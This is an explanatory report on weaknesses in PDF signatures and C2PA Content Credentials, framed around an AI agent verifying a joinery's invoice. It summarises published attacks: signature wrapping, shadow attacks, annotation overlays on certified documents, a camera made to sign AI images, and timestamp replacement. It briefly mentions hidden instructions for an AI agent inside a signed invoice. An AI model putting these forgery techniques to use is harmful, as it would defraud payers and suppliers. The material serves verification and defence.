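Researchers tested three classes of attack on PDF signatures. Universal signature forgery damaged the information needed to check the signature, and some viewers treated the failed check as a success. This worked fully on four viewers. Incremental saving attacks added new content to the file, which 11 viewers failed to recognise as a change. Signature wrapping moved the signed data within the file, so that 17 viewers checked the original content but displayed something else. Of the viewers tested, only Adobe Reader 9 for Linux, last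 released in 2013, resisted all three.

An agent is more likely to check signatures through an online service than a desktop viewer, so the paper's results for online services are more relevant. The researchers fooled six of the eight services they tried and couldn't evaluate a seventh because it rejected even valid documents. Only a newer version of the Digital Signature Service (DSS), open-source software developed for European signatures, passed. An older version failed.

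The PDF Association replied within two weeks. *Recently identified PDF digital signature vulnerabilities* (Johnson and Wyatt, 2019) argued that the attacks don't work on software that follows PAdES closely and refuses malformed files. It also rejected the researchers' claim that the specification made the byte range optional, saying every version had required it. This defends the standards reasonably well, but it doesn't help a retailer whose software doesn't follow them. Some of the services that failed were built to check European signatures.

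*Shadow Attacks* (Mainka, Mladenov and Rohlmann, 2021) describes later attacks that didn't need malformed files. The attacker helps to prepare a document before somebody else signs it, and hides extra content in the file. The signer approves the visible page, and the attacker later makes the hidden content appear. This succeeded fully against 16 of 29 PDF viewers. Ten more gave the same warning for this change as for a harmless one, such as a second signature, so a user couldn't tell which had happened.

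A shadow attack requires access to the file before signing, so someone who intercepts the joinery's invoice couldn't use one. A dishonest bookkeeper could use one so that the owner signs an invoice showing 4417 and the retailer sees 9052.

Rohlmann and colleagues then studied certified documents. In their example, which is close to the joinery's case, an attacker replaces the payee and account number in a contract and raises the payment from $100 to $100,000. The attacker can cover the original text with a permitted annotation (the "evil annotation" attack) or with the visible part of an added signature (the "sneaky signature" attack), and both methods leave the certified bytes intact.

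The first attack worked on 15 of 26 PDF viewers and the second on eight, using only features that the specification allowed. When the attacks also exploited programming errors, they worked on 18 and 15 viewers respectively. Only the macOS versions of PDF Editor 6 Pro and PDFelement Pro resisted every attack, partly because they were stricter than the specification and rejected a certified document after any annotation, even a permitted one.

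| Study | What the attacker needs | Viewers tested | Viewers fully deceived | Viewers that resisted everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mladenov and colleagues | A PDF signed by a trusted signer | 22 | 21 | 1 |
| Mainka and colleagues | Access to the PDF before and after signing | 29 | 16 | 3 |
| Rohlmann and colleagues | A certified PDF that allows additions | 26 | 15 by annotations, 8 by added signatures | 2 |

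The attacks and the lists of viewers changed between studies, and the studies counted the same program on different operating systems differently, so the percentages don't measure how the viewers improved. The studies show only which attacks were possible, not how often criminals used them.

Certification at P1 should block both attacks on certified documents because it permits no additions. However, 11 of the 26 viewers didn't apply the permission levels correctly, so the joinery's choice of P1 might not have protected a retailer using one of them.

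### Fixes, and flaws found since

The researchers reported each set of attacks to the software companies before publishing it. The companies fixed the 2019 flaws, but Mainka and colleagues found that those fixes didn't stop the shadow attacks. When they retested the viewers on 7 December 2020, seven months after reporting the new problem, 15 of the 26 affected programs had a working fix. Five of the other 11 had received no update.

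To fix this, Adobe and the maker of PDF Architect said that their software now compares the document with and without the later addition. LibreOffice began to notify users that a signature covers only part of a file if anything follows the signature. For the attacks on certified documents, Adobe, Foxit and LibreOffice released patches in late 2020 or early 2021.

Rohlmann and colleagues also proposed changing the PDF specification to ban the three kinds of annotation that can insert new text or pictures into a certified document, and to require owners to set the position of every signature field before certification. They took these proposals to DIN and ISO, the German and international standards bodies. They considered the existing defences "only a patchwork" and thought PDF needed a new way to allow additions without weakening integrity.

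More recent flaws suggest that they were at least partly right. In December 2025, Adobe fixed two errors in how Acrobat and Reader verify signatures, after researchers at Graz University of Technology and the Austrian security centre A-SIT reported them (Adobe, 2025). Adobe rated both as moderate, at 3.3 out of 10, and knew of no attacks that used them. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) first recorded that an attack needed no action by the user. Adobe corrected this in April 2026, and NVD's *CVE-2025-64787* now states that the user has to interact with a signature.

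Foxit also had several problems. NVD's *CVE-2025-55311* describes one that let a crafted PDF hide later changes from the signature check. *CVE-2025-59803* (2025), from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes another, in which signing could trigger changes elsewhere in the document, so the signed version differed from what the signer had read. This is much like a shadow attack, which the original paper described four years earlier. Foxit has released fixes for both.

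These reports concern individual products, so they don't show how well current viewers perform in general. There seems to be no retest from 2025 or 2026 on the scale of the Bochum studies. An updated viewer from a large company probably resists the published attacks, but it would be risky to assume the same of a little-used program or an old library inside an invoicing system. Mainka and colleagues didn't test software libraries because libraries don't display pages.

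Software can also reject a good signature. In *Signature validation bug in Adobe Reader*, a post on Adobe's support forum, rasmus-tt (2026) described a signed file that DSS accepted but Adobe Reader marked as invalid, and traced the difference to form fields in an embedded PDF. This is one unconfirmed report, but such a disagreement could delay an honest supplier's payment.

### The signed bytes and the displayed page

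The bytes of a PDF are more like instructions for drawing a page than a picture of it. Two programs can draw different pages from the same instructions, and so can one program at different times. The signature protects the instructions, not the drawn page that the clerk or the model judges.

A signed PDF can sometimes display different content without any change to the file. Popescu (2012), in *Hiding Malicious Content in PDF Documents*, demonstrated this with a file that was both a PDF and a TIFF image. The victim signed what looked like an ordinary PDF, but a program that opened the file as an image showed different content. The signature remained valid because the file itself had not changed. A recent Foxit flaw had a similar effect because, according to PT Security's *Foxit · Foxit Pdf Editor · CVE-2025-59802*, the signature didn't cover whether certain layers of the document were visible,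 so a script could show or hide them after signing.

A person's PDF viewer both draws the page and checks the signature, whereas an agent may use a library to check the signature, a converter to draw the page, and a third program to extract the text. Suppose somebody has added an update to the joinery's signed invoice that displays 9052 over 4417. The library might find that the original signature is valid for the first 100,000 bytes, while the converter draws the latest version of the page. The agent would then receive a picture showing 9052 and a signature result of "valid", even though each program had worked correctly.

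The way software reports its result can make this worse. Mladenov and colleagues found that DSS gave one field for the overall result and another for how much of the document the signature covered. If an invoicing system passes only the overall result to the agent, the agent doesn't receive the warning about partial coverage. People can miss warnings too. In most viewers that Rohlmann and colleagues tested, the simpler versions of their attacks were visible in a side panel, but no viewer opened that panel automatically. They wrote that even experts found the warnings hard to interpret.

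Several existing measures would help with an invoice that has one signature. Mladenov and colleagues proposed accepting a signature only if its byte range covers the entire file except the space reserved for the signature itself. This check would reject the version with 9052 because it has extra bytes at the end. However, a contract with two signatures would show only the last one as valid, unless the software explained that the earlier signature covers an earlier version. Adobe's viewers let the user open the exact version that each signature covers. An agent would also need to get its page image and text from that version.

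The Bochum researchers also released a free program, PDF-Detector, which looks for hidden content before signing and for suspicious additions afterwards. In certified documents, it warns when an annotation or added signature overlaps the original content. It doesn't verify the signature itself, so it can only supplement the normal check.

Even with these measures, programs may display the same file differently, particularly if it contains scripts or optional layers. The measures also don't remove hidden text, including any instructions for an AI agent that were in the invoice when the joinery signed it. Content Credentials, which can also be attached to a PDF, depend on signed bytes in much the same way.

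## What do Content Credentials record about a document?

Content Credentials are signed records that a program attaches to a file to show how it was made. They can show, for example, which software created the file, what edits followed and whether AI produced any of it. The specification comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body at the Linux Foundation. A PDF signature is evidence of who signed a file and whether the signed bytes have changed, but it doesn't show how the file was made.

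For invoices, the main weakness is that the signature usually belongs to the software maker, not the supplier. A valid record can show which invoicing program produced a file without showing that the file came from the joinery. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) also warns against relying on C2PA yet for high-stakes uses such as financial disclosures.

### The parts of a manifest

A manifest is one signed record within a file's Content Credentials, and a file can contain several. Version 2.3 of the specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), gives every manifest the same parts:

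- **Assertions** are separate statements about the file. One lists actions, such as creating or cropping, and others may hold a thumbnail, camera details or a hash of the file.
- **The claim** lists the assertions, with a hash of each, and names the software that put them together.
- **The claim signature** is a digital signature on the claim.

Suppose the joinery's invoicing program supports Content Credentials. When the joinery exports an invoice, the program would do the following:

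1. It writes an assertion that it created the file, with its own name and the time.
2. It computes a hash of the invoice and puts that in a second assertion.
3. It computes a hash of each assertion and lists both hashes in the claim.
4. It signs the claim and, if it can, gets a trusted timestamp for the signature.

If somebody then changes 4417 to 9052, the invoice no longer matches the hash in the second assertion. If they also replace that hash, the assertion no longer matches the claim, and if they then change the claim to fit, it no longer matches the signature.

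Without the timestamp, the manifest stops being valid when the signer's certificate expires or the authority revokes it.

A program that later edits the invoice can add its own manifest. The new manifest begins with an action showing that the program opened an existing file, and it links to the earlier manifest through an "ingredient" assertion. The newest manifest is the active one, and only its hash should match the current file, because the older hashes were computed from earlier versions.

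Later software can also remove some assertions from the earlier manifests, such as the place where someone took a photograph. It must record what it removed, and it must not remove the list of actions or the file's hash.

The history can still have gaps. C2PA (2025) notes that a program may change a file without updating its record, and that a later program can then add a new manifest. The relying party would have to trust the newest signer, because nobody recorded what happened in between.

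### Hard and soft binding

The hash of the file is a hard binding, which ties a manifest to one exact file. The manifest normally sits inside the file, so it can't be part of its own hash. If the joinery's PDF were 112,000 bytes long, including 12,000 for the Content Credentials, the program would record the position of those 12,000 bytes and compute the hash from the other 100,000.

A PDF signature lists the bytes it covers, but a hard binding of this kind lists the bytes it leaves out. If somebody adds 3,000 bytes to the end of the file, the PDF signature still matches, but the manifest's hash does not, because it also covers the extra bytes. The program may also leave ordinary metadata, such as a title or author field, out of the hash, though C2PA recommends including it.

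A soft binding helps software find a manifest that has been separated from its file. It can be an invisible watermark in the page or a fingerprint, which is a value computed from the page's appearance. If somebody scans the invoice, a program could look for the watermark or compute the fingerprint again, then search an online repository for the matching manifest.

Finding the manifest doesn't show that the page is unchanged. A fingerprint has to match near-duplicates to be useful, and an invoice with 9052 is a near-duplicate of one with 4417, so the altered page could lead the retailer to the genuine manifest. The hard binding would fail, but it would also fail for a scan of an unaltered page. The specification doesn't allow a soft binding to replace a hard one, and C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) warns that people can sometimes remove or fake watermarks.

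### PDFs and other document formats

The specification covers PDFs and common image formats, including JPEG, PNG and TIFF, so it can apply to scans. In November 2023, version 1.4 added support for formats built on ZIP files, such as those of Microsoft Office and OpenDocument. If a format can't hold a manifest, software can store the manifest in a separate file or online.

Version 2.3 (January 2026) added support for plain text. The program writes the manifest as a run of invisible Unicode characters. A filter that protects an AI agent from prompt injection by deleting invisible characters would also delete the manifest.

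In a PDF, the program stores the Content Credentials as an embedded file, like an attachment, with a label that lets other software find it. A viewer that doesn't support C2PA can still display the page. Version 1.4 of C2PA also introduced manifests for individual objects in a PDF, so a photograph on a page can have its own history.

A PDF can contain both a manifest and a PDF signature, but the order in which they are added matters. If the invoicing program adds the manifest first and the joinery then signs the PDF, the signature covers the manifest. But signing changes the file, so under the general rule for hard bindings the manifest's hash no longer matches. C2PA revised its guidance on combining the two in version 1.3, and a program designed for both may avoid this problem.

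If the manifest is added after the invoice is signed, a viewer may warn about the addition. A retailer that accepts only signatures covering the whole file would reject the invoice, and so would one that enforces certification at P1.

Common tools lag behind the specification. The Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that promotes Content Credentials, maintains an open-source library that many developers use. As of 2025, that library could read manifests in PDFs but not write them. DCMI, a metadata organisation, lists Photoshop, Lightroom and Firefly as the Adobe programs that support Content Credentials, and people use these mainly for images. Some companies may add manifests to PDFs with their own software, but the joinery shouldn't assume that its invoicing program can. C2PA advises buyers to ask for a demonstration in the workflow they use.

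### Who signs, and which signers count as trusted

The software or hardware vendor normally provides the claim signature, as *Identity Assertion* (2024) explains. Its publisher, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), is separate from C2PA. According to Quinn (2025), C2PA removed all references to the identity of people and organisations from its core specification in version 2.0, released in January 2024.

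The C2PA Trust List has the same focus. It lists the certification authorities that C2PA accepts for issuing certificates to hardware and software. A checking program can report three main results for a file with intact or missing credentials, which C2PA defines as follows:

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid | The record and the file are intact, but the signer may not be on the trust list |
| Trusted | The record and the file are intact, and the signer is on the trust list |
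| No Content Credentials found | The software never added any, or the file lost them |

A software company gets its signatures accepted as trusted by going through C2PA's conformance programme, which began in June 2025. The programme assesses products that write manifests, products that check them, and certification authorities. It has two assurance levels for products that write manifests, and the higher one requires stronger protection of the signing key and the software that uses it. Google said in September 2025 that the camera app on its Pixel 10 phone had reached Level 2, then the highest.

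By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest. By contrast, C2PA (2026) reports that 6,000 members and affiliates have live applications of Content Credentials. A company can say that its product follows the specification without going through the programme, so a retailer can't infer from the logo alone that anyone has assessed the product.

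The assessment covers the product, not the honesty of its users. The specification separates "created" assertions, which the signer vouches for, from "gathered" assertions, which the signer only passes on. It gives information typed in by a person as an example of a gathered assertion. If the joinery's owner types the firm's name into the invoicing program, the manifest can include that name without the signer vouching for it.

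CAWG's identity assertion partly fills this gap by letting a person or organisation prove control of a digital identity and state their role in making the file. The retailer could then look for the joinery's name as well as the software company's, provided its checking program supports the extra specification and is set to accept whoever confirmed the identity. Quinn notes that checking programs may also accept authorities beyond C2PA's list, but each developer decides how.

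### Has ISO published the specification?

ISO had not published Content Credentials as a standard by July 2026, as far as its own and national listings show. Readers could assume otherwise because C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) calls the specification an "international standard", and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025) expected ISO certification by 2025.

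The project came close to publication. ISO's *Authenticity of Information* listed it as ISO/DIS 22144, a draft international standard open for comment by ISO's members. A positive vote would have led to publication, according to ASIS&T's *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information*. ASIS&T, an association of information scientists, voted no and asked for corrections to the list of referenced standards, but one organisation's response doesn't explain the outcome.

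In July 2026, DIN's *Authenticity of information* listed the project as ISO/CD 22144. "CD" means committee draft, the stage before a draft international standard, so the project seems to have gone back a stage. ISS's *ISO/CD 32008* describes a separate draft that covers extensions for PDFs. The comment period for that draft closed in August 2025.

Some of the confusion may come from JPEG Trust, a related standard that also deals with the provenance of media. ISO has published that one, as ISS's *ISO/IEC 21617-1* (2025) confirms. A supplier who claims to use "the ISO standard" for provenance could mean either.

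### An invoice from the joinery's software

Suppose the joinery's software has passed the conformance programme and its manifest contains no identity assertion. When the retailer receives the invoice and checks the original PDF, the result again depends on what happened to the invoice.

| What happened | Result of a correct check |
|---|---|
| Nobody changed the invoice | Trusted, created by the invoicing program |
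| Somebody changed 4417 to 9052 and left the old manifest in place | Invalid |
| Somebody changed it in an approved editing program that added a manifest | Trusted, with an edit in the history |
| Somebody changed it and the file lost its manifest | No Content Credentials found |
| A stranger used the same invoicing program to fabricate an invoice | Trusted, created by the invoicing program |
| An employee entered 9052 before exporting the invoice | Trusted, created by the invoicing program |

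The stranger's invoice is the most serious problem. The software company signs for all its customers, so anyone with an account may be able to produce an invoice with the joinery's letterhead and a trusted manifest. A PDF signature in the joinery's own name would distinguish the joinery's real invoices from the stranger's, as would an identity assertion if the retailer knew to expect one.

The manifest accurately records that somebody opened and edited the invoice after the joinery exported it, but an agent that receives only the word "trusted" won't see this. The agent would need to read the manifest's list of actions, and even that might show only that an edit took place, without the old and new account numbers.

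An "invalid" result means that the file and its record don't match. This gives the retailer a good reason not to pay from that copy, though a program can cause the same result by saving a genuine invoice again without updating its record.

### An invoice from an image generator

Suppose a stranger asks an image generator for an invoice in the joinery's name, with the account ending in 9052. Some generators, including Adobe's Firefly, support Content Credentials. If the stranger used one of these, the manifest would record that the image was created, the time, the generator's name and a label for the type of source. The generator's company would sign the manifest.

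C2PA describes four labels that could apply to an invoice:

| Label in the manifest | Meaning | Possible invoice |
|---|---|---|
| trainedAlgorithmicMedia | An AI model made the whole thing | A fabricated page |
| compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | AI changed or improved an existing file | A real invoice with a new account number, or a scan that AI made sharper |
| compositeSynthetic | The file combines several elements, at least one made by AI | A real invoice with an AI-made logo |
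| humanEdits | A person made the edit | A real invoice that somebody altered by hand |

The first label should make the retailer stop, since an ordinary invoicing program would not normally produce a page that way. The label is better evidence than a general AI model's assessment of the picture, because the generator's company is describing its own output and the label is there even if the picture has no visible flaws.

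The other labels are harder to interpret. An AI label on part of an invoice doesn't prove fraud, because someone may have used AI to sharpen a genuine scan. A label such as humanEdits doesn't show that the invoice is genuine, since a forger can change an account number without AI.

A manifest can also mark which part of a file AI changed. In a PDF, this can be a range of paragraphs or a rectangle on a numbered page. A rectangle over the account number gives the retailer much more reason to worry than one over the logo. However, the program may leave out the location, and some editing tools can't record it precisely.

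Version 2.4 (April 2026) added a separate AI disclosure assertion. It must give the type of model and may add the model's name and how much a person guided it. A manifest can also include the prompt, though this is optional, so the retailer might be able to read the request that produced the false invoice. C2PA warns that prompts may contain personal information.

All of this evidence depends on the label staying with the picture. If the stranger puts the picture into a PDF, a program that supports Content Credentials may keep the picture's manifest as an ingredient. Another program may discard the manifest, and the retailer would then receive an invoice with no AI label, even though the generator had added one.

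### When there is no manifest

A missing manifest doesn't show whether an invoice is forged or authentic. Most invoicing programs may never add one, and many forgeries don't have one either. An invoice that had a manifest can also lose it when somebody takes a screenshot or exports the file again.

Suppose the retailer receives 1,000 genuine invoices and 10 forged ones, and only 20 of the genuine invoices and none of the forged ones have manifests. Before any check, an invoice has a 10 in 1,010 chance of being forged, or 0.99%. For an invoice without a manifest, the chance is 10 in 990, or 1.01%, so a missing manifest barely raises the likelihood of forgery.

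C2PA advises caution with content whose credentials are missing or invalid. For this retailer, that would mean treating 98% of its invoices as suspicious. As with a missing signature, the advice makes more sense when the supplier normally adds manifests, though a missing manifest from the joinery may just mean it changed its software.

An agent that receives only page images can't see a manifest, so it can report "none found" only if a program has checked the original PDF.

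## Do Content Credentials resist deliberate manipulation?

Content Credentials are good at detecting simple tampering, such as a changed account number in an invoice that keeps its old manifest. They offer much less protection against someone who can get a trusted device or program to sign a false file. Since 2025, security researchers have made a Nikon camera and Google's Pixel camera app sign AI-generated pictures as if they were photographs. A checking program accepted one of these pictures months after Nikon had revoked the camera's certificate. Nearly all of this evidence comes from images, but most of the problems would also affect a PDF.

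### Five goals for a provenance system

The broadest criticism is in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, by eleven researchers from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the US National Security Agency and Hacker Factor, a digital forensics company. They published it in April 2026 and revised it in June. They examined version 2.2 of the specification, some validators (the programs that check Content Credentials) and an early version of C2PA's conformance programme. A shorter paper for policymakers extends the criticism to versions 2.3 and 2.4.

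The researchers judged the system against five goals. C2PA claims only two of them, and the researchers added the other three because they think any provenance system needs them.

| Goal | What it requires | Who set it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity | Validators detect changes to the Content Credentials | C2PA |
| Weak file integrity | Validators detect changes to the file, except in bytes the signer left out of the hash | C2PA |
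| Timestamp agreement | The signing program and the validator agree on the time | The researchers |
| Validator consistency | Validators using the same version and trust lists give the same result | The researchers |
| Strong file integrity | Validators detect a change to any byte of the file | The researchers |

They concluded that C2PA meets none of the five. The study doesn't show that anyone could edit a signed invoice unnoticed. Two of the researchers gave a milder summary when they presented *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* in February 2026. They accepted that C2PA makes changes to a manifest's assertions detectable, but considered this too little to establish where a file came from.

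The later verdict seems harsher mainly because of revocation. Someone with a stolen key can sign any claim, and if the validator doesn't check whether the certificate has been revoked, none of the five goals holds. An attacker without the key who changed the account number would still invalidate the joinery's manifest, as long as the invoicing program had included the page's content in the hash.

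### The Nikon camera

Nikon's Z6 III shows what can go wrong when the signing device is faulty. Nikon added Content Credentials to the camera in an August 2025 software update and presented the function as a way to protect people and companies from the effects of falsified images.

About a week later, the photographer Adam Horshack found a flaw in the camera's multiple-exposure mode that let the camera sign a picture it hadn't taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) noted that the C2PA function was officially still in beta, although the public could use it. Nikon soon suspended the service, and Nikon Rumors reprinted the notice in *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025).

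Horshack then got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* reports that this was an exact digital copy of the AI image, not a photograph of a screen. He didn't have to break the camera's cryptography, according to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*. The signature correctly showed that this camera had signed those bytes, but the camera had not checked that the picture came from its own sensor.

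Suspending the service stopped new users from getting certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud service. Nikon therefore decided to revoke every certificate it had issued, as Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* also reports. Nikon told photographers that even the credentials on their genuine pictures no longer counted as proof of origin. A similar flaw in the joinery's invoicing program could invalidate the manifests of all the program's customers at once.

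Some validators continued to accept the false picture. C2PA's development software could check for revoked certificates, but PetaPixel reported that the available validators didn't do so by default. When Horshack forced the check, his pictures correctly failed validation. He asked the developers of one widely used tool to enable the check by default.

Nikon more likely revoked Horshack's certificate in September 2025 than in November, the date given in the UMBC group's policy paper. Nikon announced the revocation by email in September, and Horshack's forced check was already rejecting his pictures that month. The November date also conflicts with the paper's own statement that a validator accepted the picture "over six months later", because the paper is dated 23 April 2026, less than six months after the start of November. Nikon may have revoked other certificates later.

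The UMBC group tested the pug picture with two validators that had passed the conformance programme. Adobe's Inspect reported that the signature was valid, while Verifieddit reported that it was invalid. Neither reported the revocation.

### Why a validator may skip the revocation check

According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, C2PA made revocation checks optional to protect privacy. The specification allows only the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), in which the validator queries an online service about a single certificate. The service's operator can then see which certificates people are checking, and when.

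The researchers object to both points. They consider the revocation check essential, and they argue that a certificate revocation list, which C2PA prohibits, would protect privacy better because the validator downloads the whole list and looks up the certificate itself.

The privacy concern is more convincing for a journalist checking a photograph from a war zone than for a retailer checking an invoice. The joinery's software company may sign every customer's invoices with the same certificate, so a query about that certificate would reveal little about the retailer.

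Using a public validator may reveal confidential information to its operator. *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems* (McCollum, 2026) describes the UMBC group's finding that "upload-to-verify" websites receive the whole file, its provenance data and the user's internet address. For an invoice, that would include the supplier's bank details. Even a validator that checked files on the user's own computer contacted a server every minute during a session.

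### Timestamps, excluded bytes and expiry

The UMBC group found the timestamp problem using formal methods: they built a mathematical model of the system and worked out what an attacker could do in it. They found that the signer and the validator reliably agree on a manifest's assertions, but not on its trusted timestamp. The timestamp protects the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so an attacker can replace it. The researchers replaced the timestamp on an image, and validators displayed the new date without warning that it might not be the original.

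An honest timestamp service always adds the current time, so any replacement timestamp it issues should be later than the original. But even a later timestamp could make a genuine invoice look suspicious. Suppose the joinery's software company signed an invoice on Monday and a thief stole its signing key on Wednesday. The original timestamp would show that the invoice came before the theft, but a replacement from Friday would not.

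*How to Hack Time, With C2PA* (Buchanan, October 2026) shows an error in the other direction. It includes an image of winning lottery numbers with a verified timestamp from hours before the draw. The timestamp service had worked correctly, and Buchanan blamed the specification's design. The trick seems to require control of the signing, so someone who merely intercepted the joinery's invoice couldn't use it.

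Another weakness is that a signer can leave part of the file out of the hash. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves out a photograph's GPS location so that people can remove it later for privacy. The UMBC group changed the location in one of these photographs, and a validator called Proofmode Verify displayed the false location without detecting the change. The researchers suggest handling such removals with additional signatures, so that the original signature could cover everything.

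A manifest can also fail validation when nobody has changed the file. The same image file from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later. By contrast, the C2PA specification describes a photograph from a C2PA-enabled camera whose manifest "would remain valid indefinitely". The UMBC group attributes failures like Arizona's partly to expired certificates. Trusted timestamps are supposed to prevent these failures, but C2PA makes them optional.

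For comparison, the researchers cite a US rule that requires lenders to keep certain records for 25 months. An auditor who opened an invoice two years after payment might find that its manifest no longer passed validation, and would have to work out whether the cause was tampering or just the manifest's age.

### Which problems carry over to PDFs

The UMBC group demonstrated these problems with images. Most of the findings should also apply to a PDF invoice, because the rules for certificates, signatures and timestamps are mostly the same for every file format. The details would depend on the program that signs the PDF and the validator that checks it.

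| Finding | Where the fault lies | Effect on a PDF invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Validators accept revoked certificates | The specification makes the check optional, and many validators skip it | The same |
| Somebody can replace a timestamp | The specification | The same |
| Validators contradict each other | Both, because the rules are loose and products apply them differently | Probably similar, but untested |
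| Some bytes are unprotected | The specification allows it, and each product chooses which bytes | Depends on what the invoicing program leaves out |
| Manifests expire | Both, because timestamps are optional and some signers lack them | The same, and more serious for records that companies keep for years |
| Certification involves little testing | The conformance programme | The same |

The validators disagreed partly because manifests don't always show which version of the specification they follow, and because validators may ignore malformed fields. Users could get different answers about whether AI had made an image. An agent would normally use only one validator, so it might never find out that another would give the opposite answer.

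The conformance programme doesn't settle whether Content Credentials resist deliberate manipulation. The UMBC group found that it relies largely on what companies report about their own products, without examining how the products work or reviewing their source code. It also sets no security requirements for validators, so a retailer can't assume that a conforming validator checks for revocation.

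PDF signatures handle some of these problems better, because their normal check includes revocation and the higher levels of PAdES store the evidence for later checks. A manifest protects better against the additions that fooled PDF viewers. An invoice with both could therefore resist more kinds of attack than one with either alone, if the software could add them without breaking either.

### When Microsoft would trust the result

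Microsoft helped to found C2PA, so its own doubts are worth noting. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, examined manifests, invisible watermarks and fingerprints, mainly for images, audio and video. They wanted to know when a relying party could be certain about a file's origin and edits, which they call high-confidence validation. They accept two ways of reaching it:

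1. The validator finds a valid manifest that a program created and signed in a highly secure environment.
2. The file has lost its manifest, but the validator finds an invisible watermark with an identifier and uses it to retrieve such a manifest from an online store.

A fingerprint doesn't qualify, and the report considers fingerprints expensive to use on a large scale, though useful to a human investigator.

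Watermarking looks doubtful for invoices. Young and colleagues note that no robust techniques exist yet for watermarking purely black-and-white images. Rewording can defeat watermarks in text, which also work badly in short passages. An invoice is mostly short text in black on white, so the retailer would usually depend on the original manifest surviving.

The report also rules out high confidence for manifests from conventional offline devices, such as offline cameras. Whoever holds such a device has unlimited time to tamper with it, and no outside service monitors what it signs. Young and colleagues recommend secure enclaves, protected areas of a device's hardware that isolate keys and sensitive operations from its other software.

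Better hardware helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the signed information is true. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, August 2026) presented an AI-generated image that validated as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel camera app, although the app had reached the conformance programme's highest level.

Apple has since taken a different approach outside C2PA. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) describes an iPhone 18 Pro camera mode that signs the picture data at the sensor, after which Apple's servers develop and sign the picture. Developers quickly objected that someone could still photograph a screen. A forged paper invoice raises the same problem, because the camera would correctly sign a photograph of it.

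A signing key is safer in an invoicing program that runs on its maker's servers than in a camera, because the maker controls the key and customers never hold the machine that signs. This is closer to the secure environment Microsoft has in mind, but a customer can still type a false account number into the program.

### Making genuine files look fake, and fake files look genuine

Young and colleagues also describe "reversal" attacks, which make a genuine file look synthetic or a synthetic file look genuine. Some are technical. Others exploit how people interpret a label, so they can work even when the label is accurate.

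Suppose a competitor wants the retailer to distrust the joinery. The competitor gets hold of a genuine invoice, uses an AI tool to sharpen the logo, and sends it on. The new manifest correctly records that AI changed part of the file. If the retailer's agent rejects every invoice with an AI label, it rejects this one, although the account number is still 4417.

To reduce this risk, Young and colleagues recommend showing where the file was edited and, where possible, a small picture of the earlier version. They also recommend showing the public only high-confidence results by default and making weaker signals available to forensic investigators. An agent following this advice would pass on the location of an edit along with the label.

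The opposite attack makes an AI-generated invoice look like ordinary human work. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) examines images that had an AI watermark in their pixels and a valid manifest that described only ordinary editing. The attacker doesn't need a stolen key. The manifest only has to omit that AI made the image, which the specification doesn't require signers to disclose.

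The two checks don't look at the same evidence. A validator tests the signature and hashes, while a watermark detector looks for a signal in the pixels. Nemecek and colleagues knew of no working system that compared the results, so each check could pass without anyone noticing the contradiction. The possible combinations are:

| Manifest | AI watermark | What the relying party learns |
|---|---|---|
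| Missing or invalid | Not found | Nothing about whether AI made the file |
| Missing or invalid | Found | AI was probably involved, but there is no reliable history |
| Valid | Not found | Only what the manifest records |
| Valid, and discloses AI | Found | The two agree |
| Valid, with no mention of AI | Found | The two contradict each other |

To test a combined check, the researchers generated 500 images and used 256-bit watermarks. They counted a watermark as present if the detector recovered more than 75% of the bits (192), compared with about 128 by chance. They prepared the images with a watermark, a manifest, both or neither. They also compressed the watermarked images, cropped them or simulated screenshots of them, then signed the results again. The combined check sorted all 3,500 resulting images correctly.

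This is good evidence that the two signals are easy to compare, but weaker evidence of how the check would perform against a determined forger, because all the images were made with one generator and one watermarking method, and nobody tried to remove the watermarks. Nemecek and colleagues cite other research in which people removed watermarks. They also signed the manifests with their own certificate, which C2PA's validators would label "valid" but not "trusted". A retailer that accepted only trusted manifests would have rejected those files, but a trusted editing program could produce a similar contradiction if it failed to record that AI had made the original.

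Many forgeries would have neither a watermark nor a C2PA-style label. A survey that the paper cites found that only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking and 18% supported such labels.

When the signals conflict, the watermark detector may be wrong. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found that Google's detector for its SynthID watermark labelled five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google updated the detector after the investigation. A conflict is therefore a reason to look more closely at an invoice, but it doesn't show which signal is correct.

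### What C2PA has changed, and what its supporters claim

The UMBC group reports that C2PA adopted some of its suggestions in version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026, as did Google in the Pixel 10 Pro. The group found that version 2.4, from April, addressed none of its concerns. C2PA doesn't seem to have published a detailed reply to the study.

Version 2.3 also lets a signing certificate reflect how secure the device or program was, even if it signed offline, according to Young and colleagues. A validator could then treat a manifest from a well-protected server differently from one made on an ordinary camera. This works only if the security level is accurate and the validator displays it. Their report recommends that C2PA ensure the levels are accurate and decide how they should affect what users see. It also recommends that C2PA update its lists of trusted signers after security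 incidents, which would have helped in the Nikon case.

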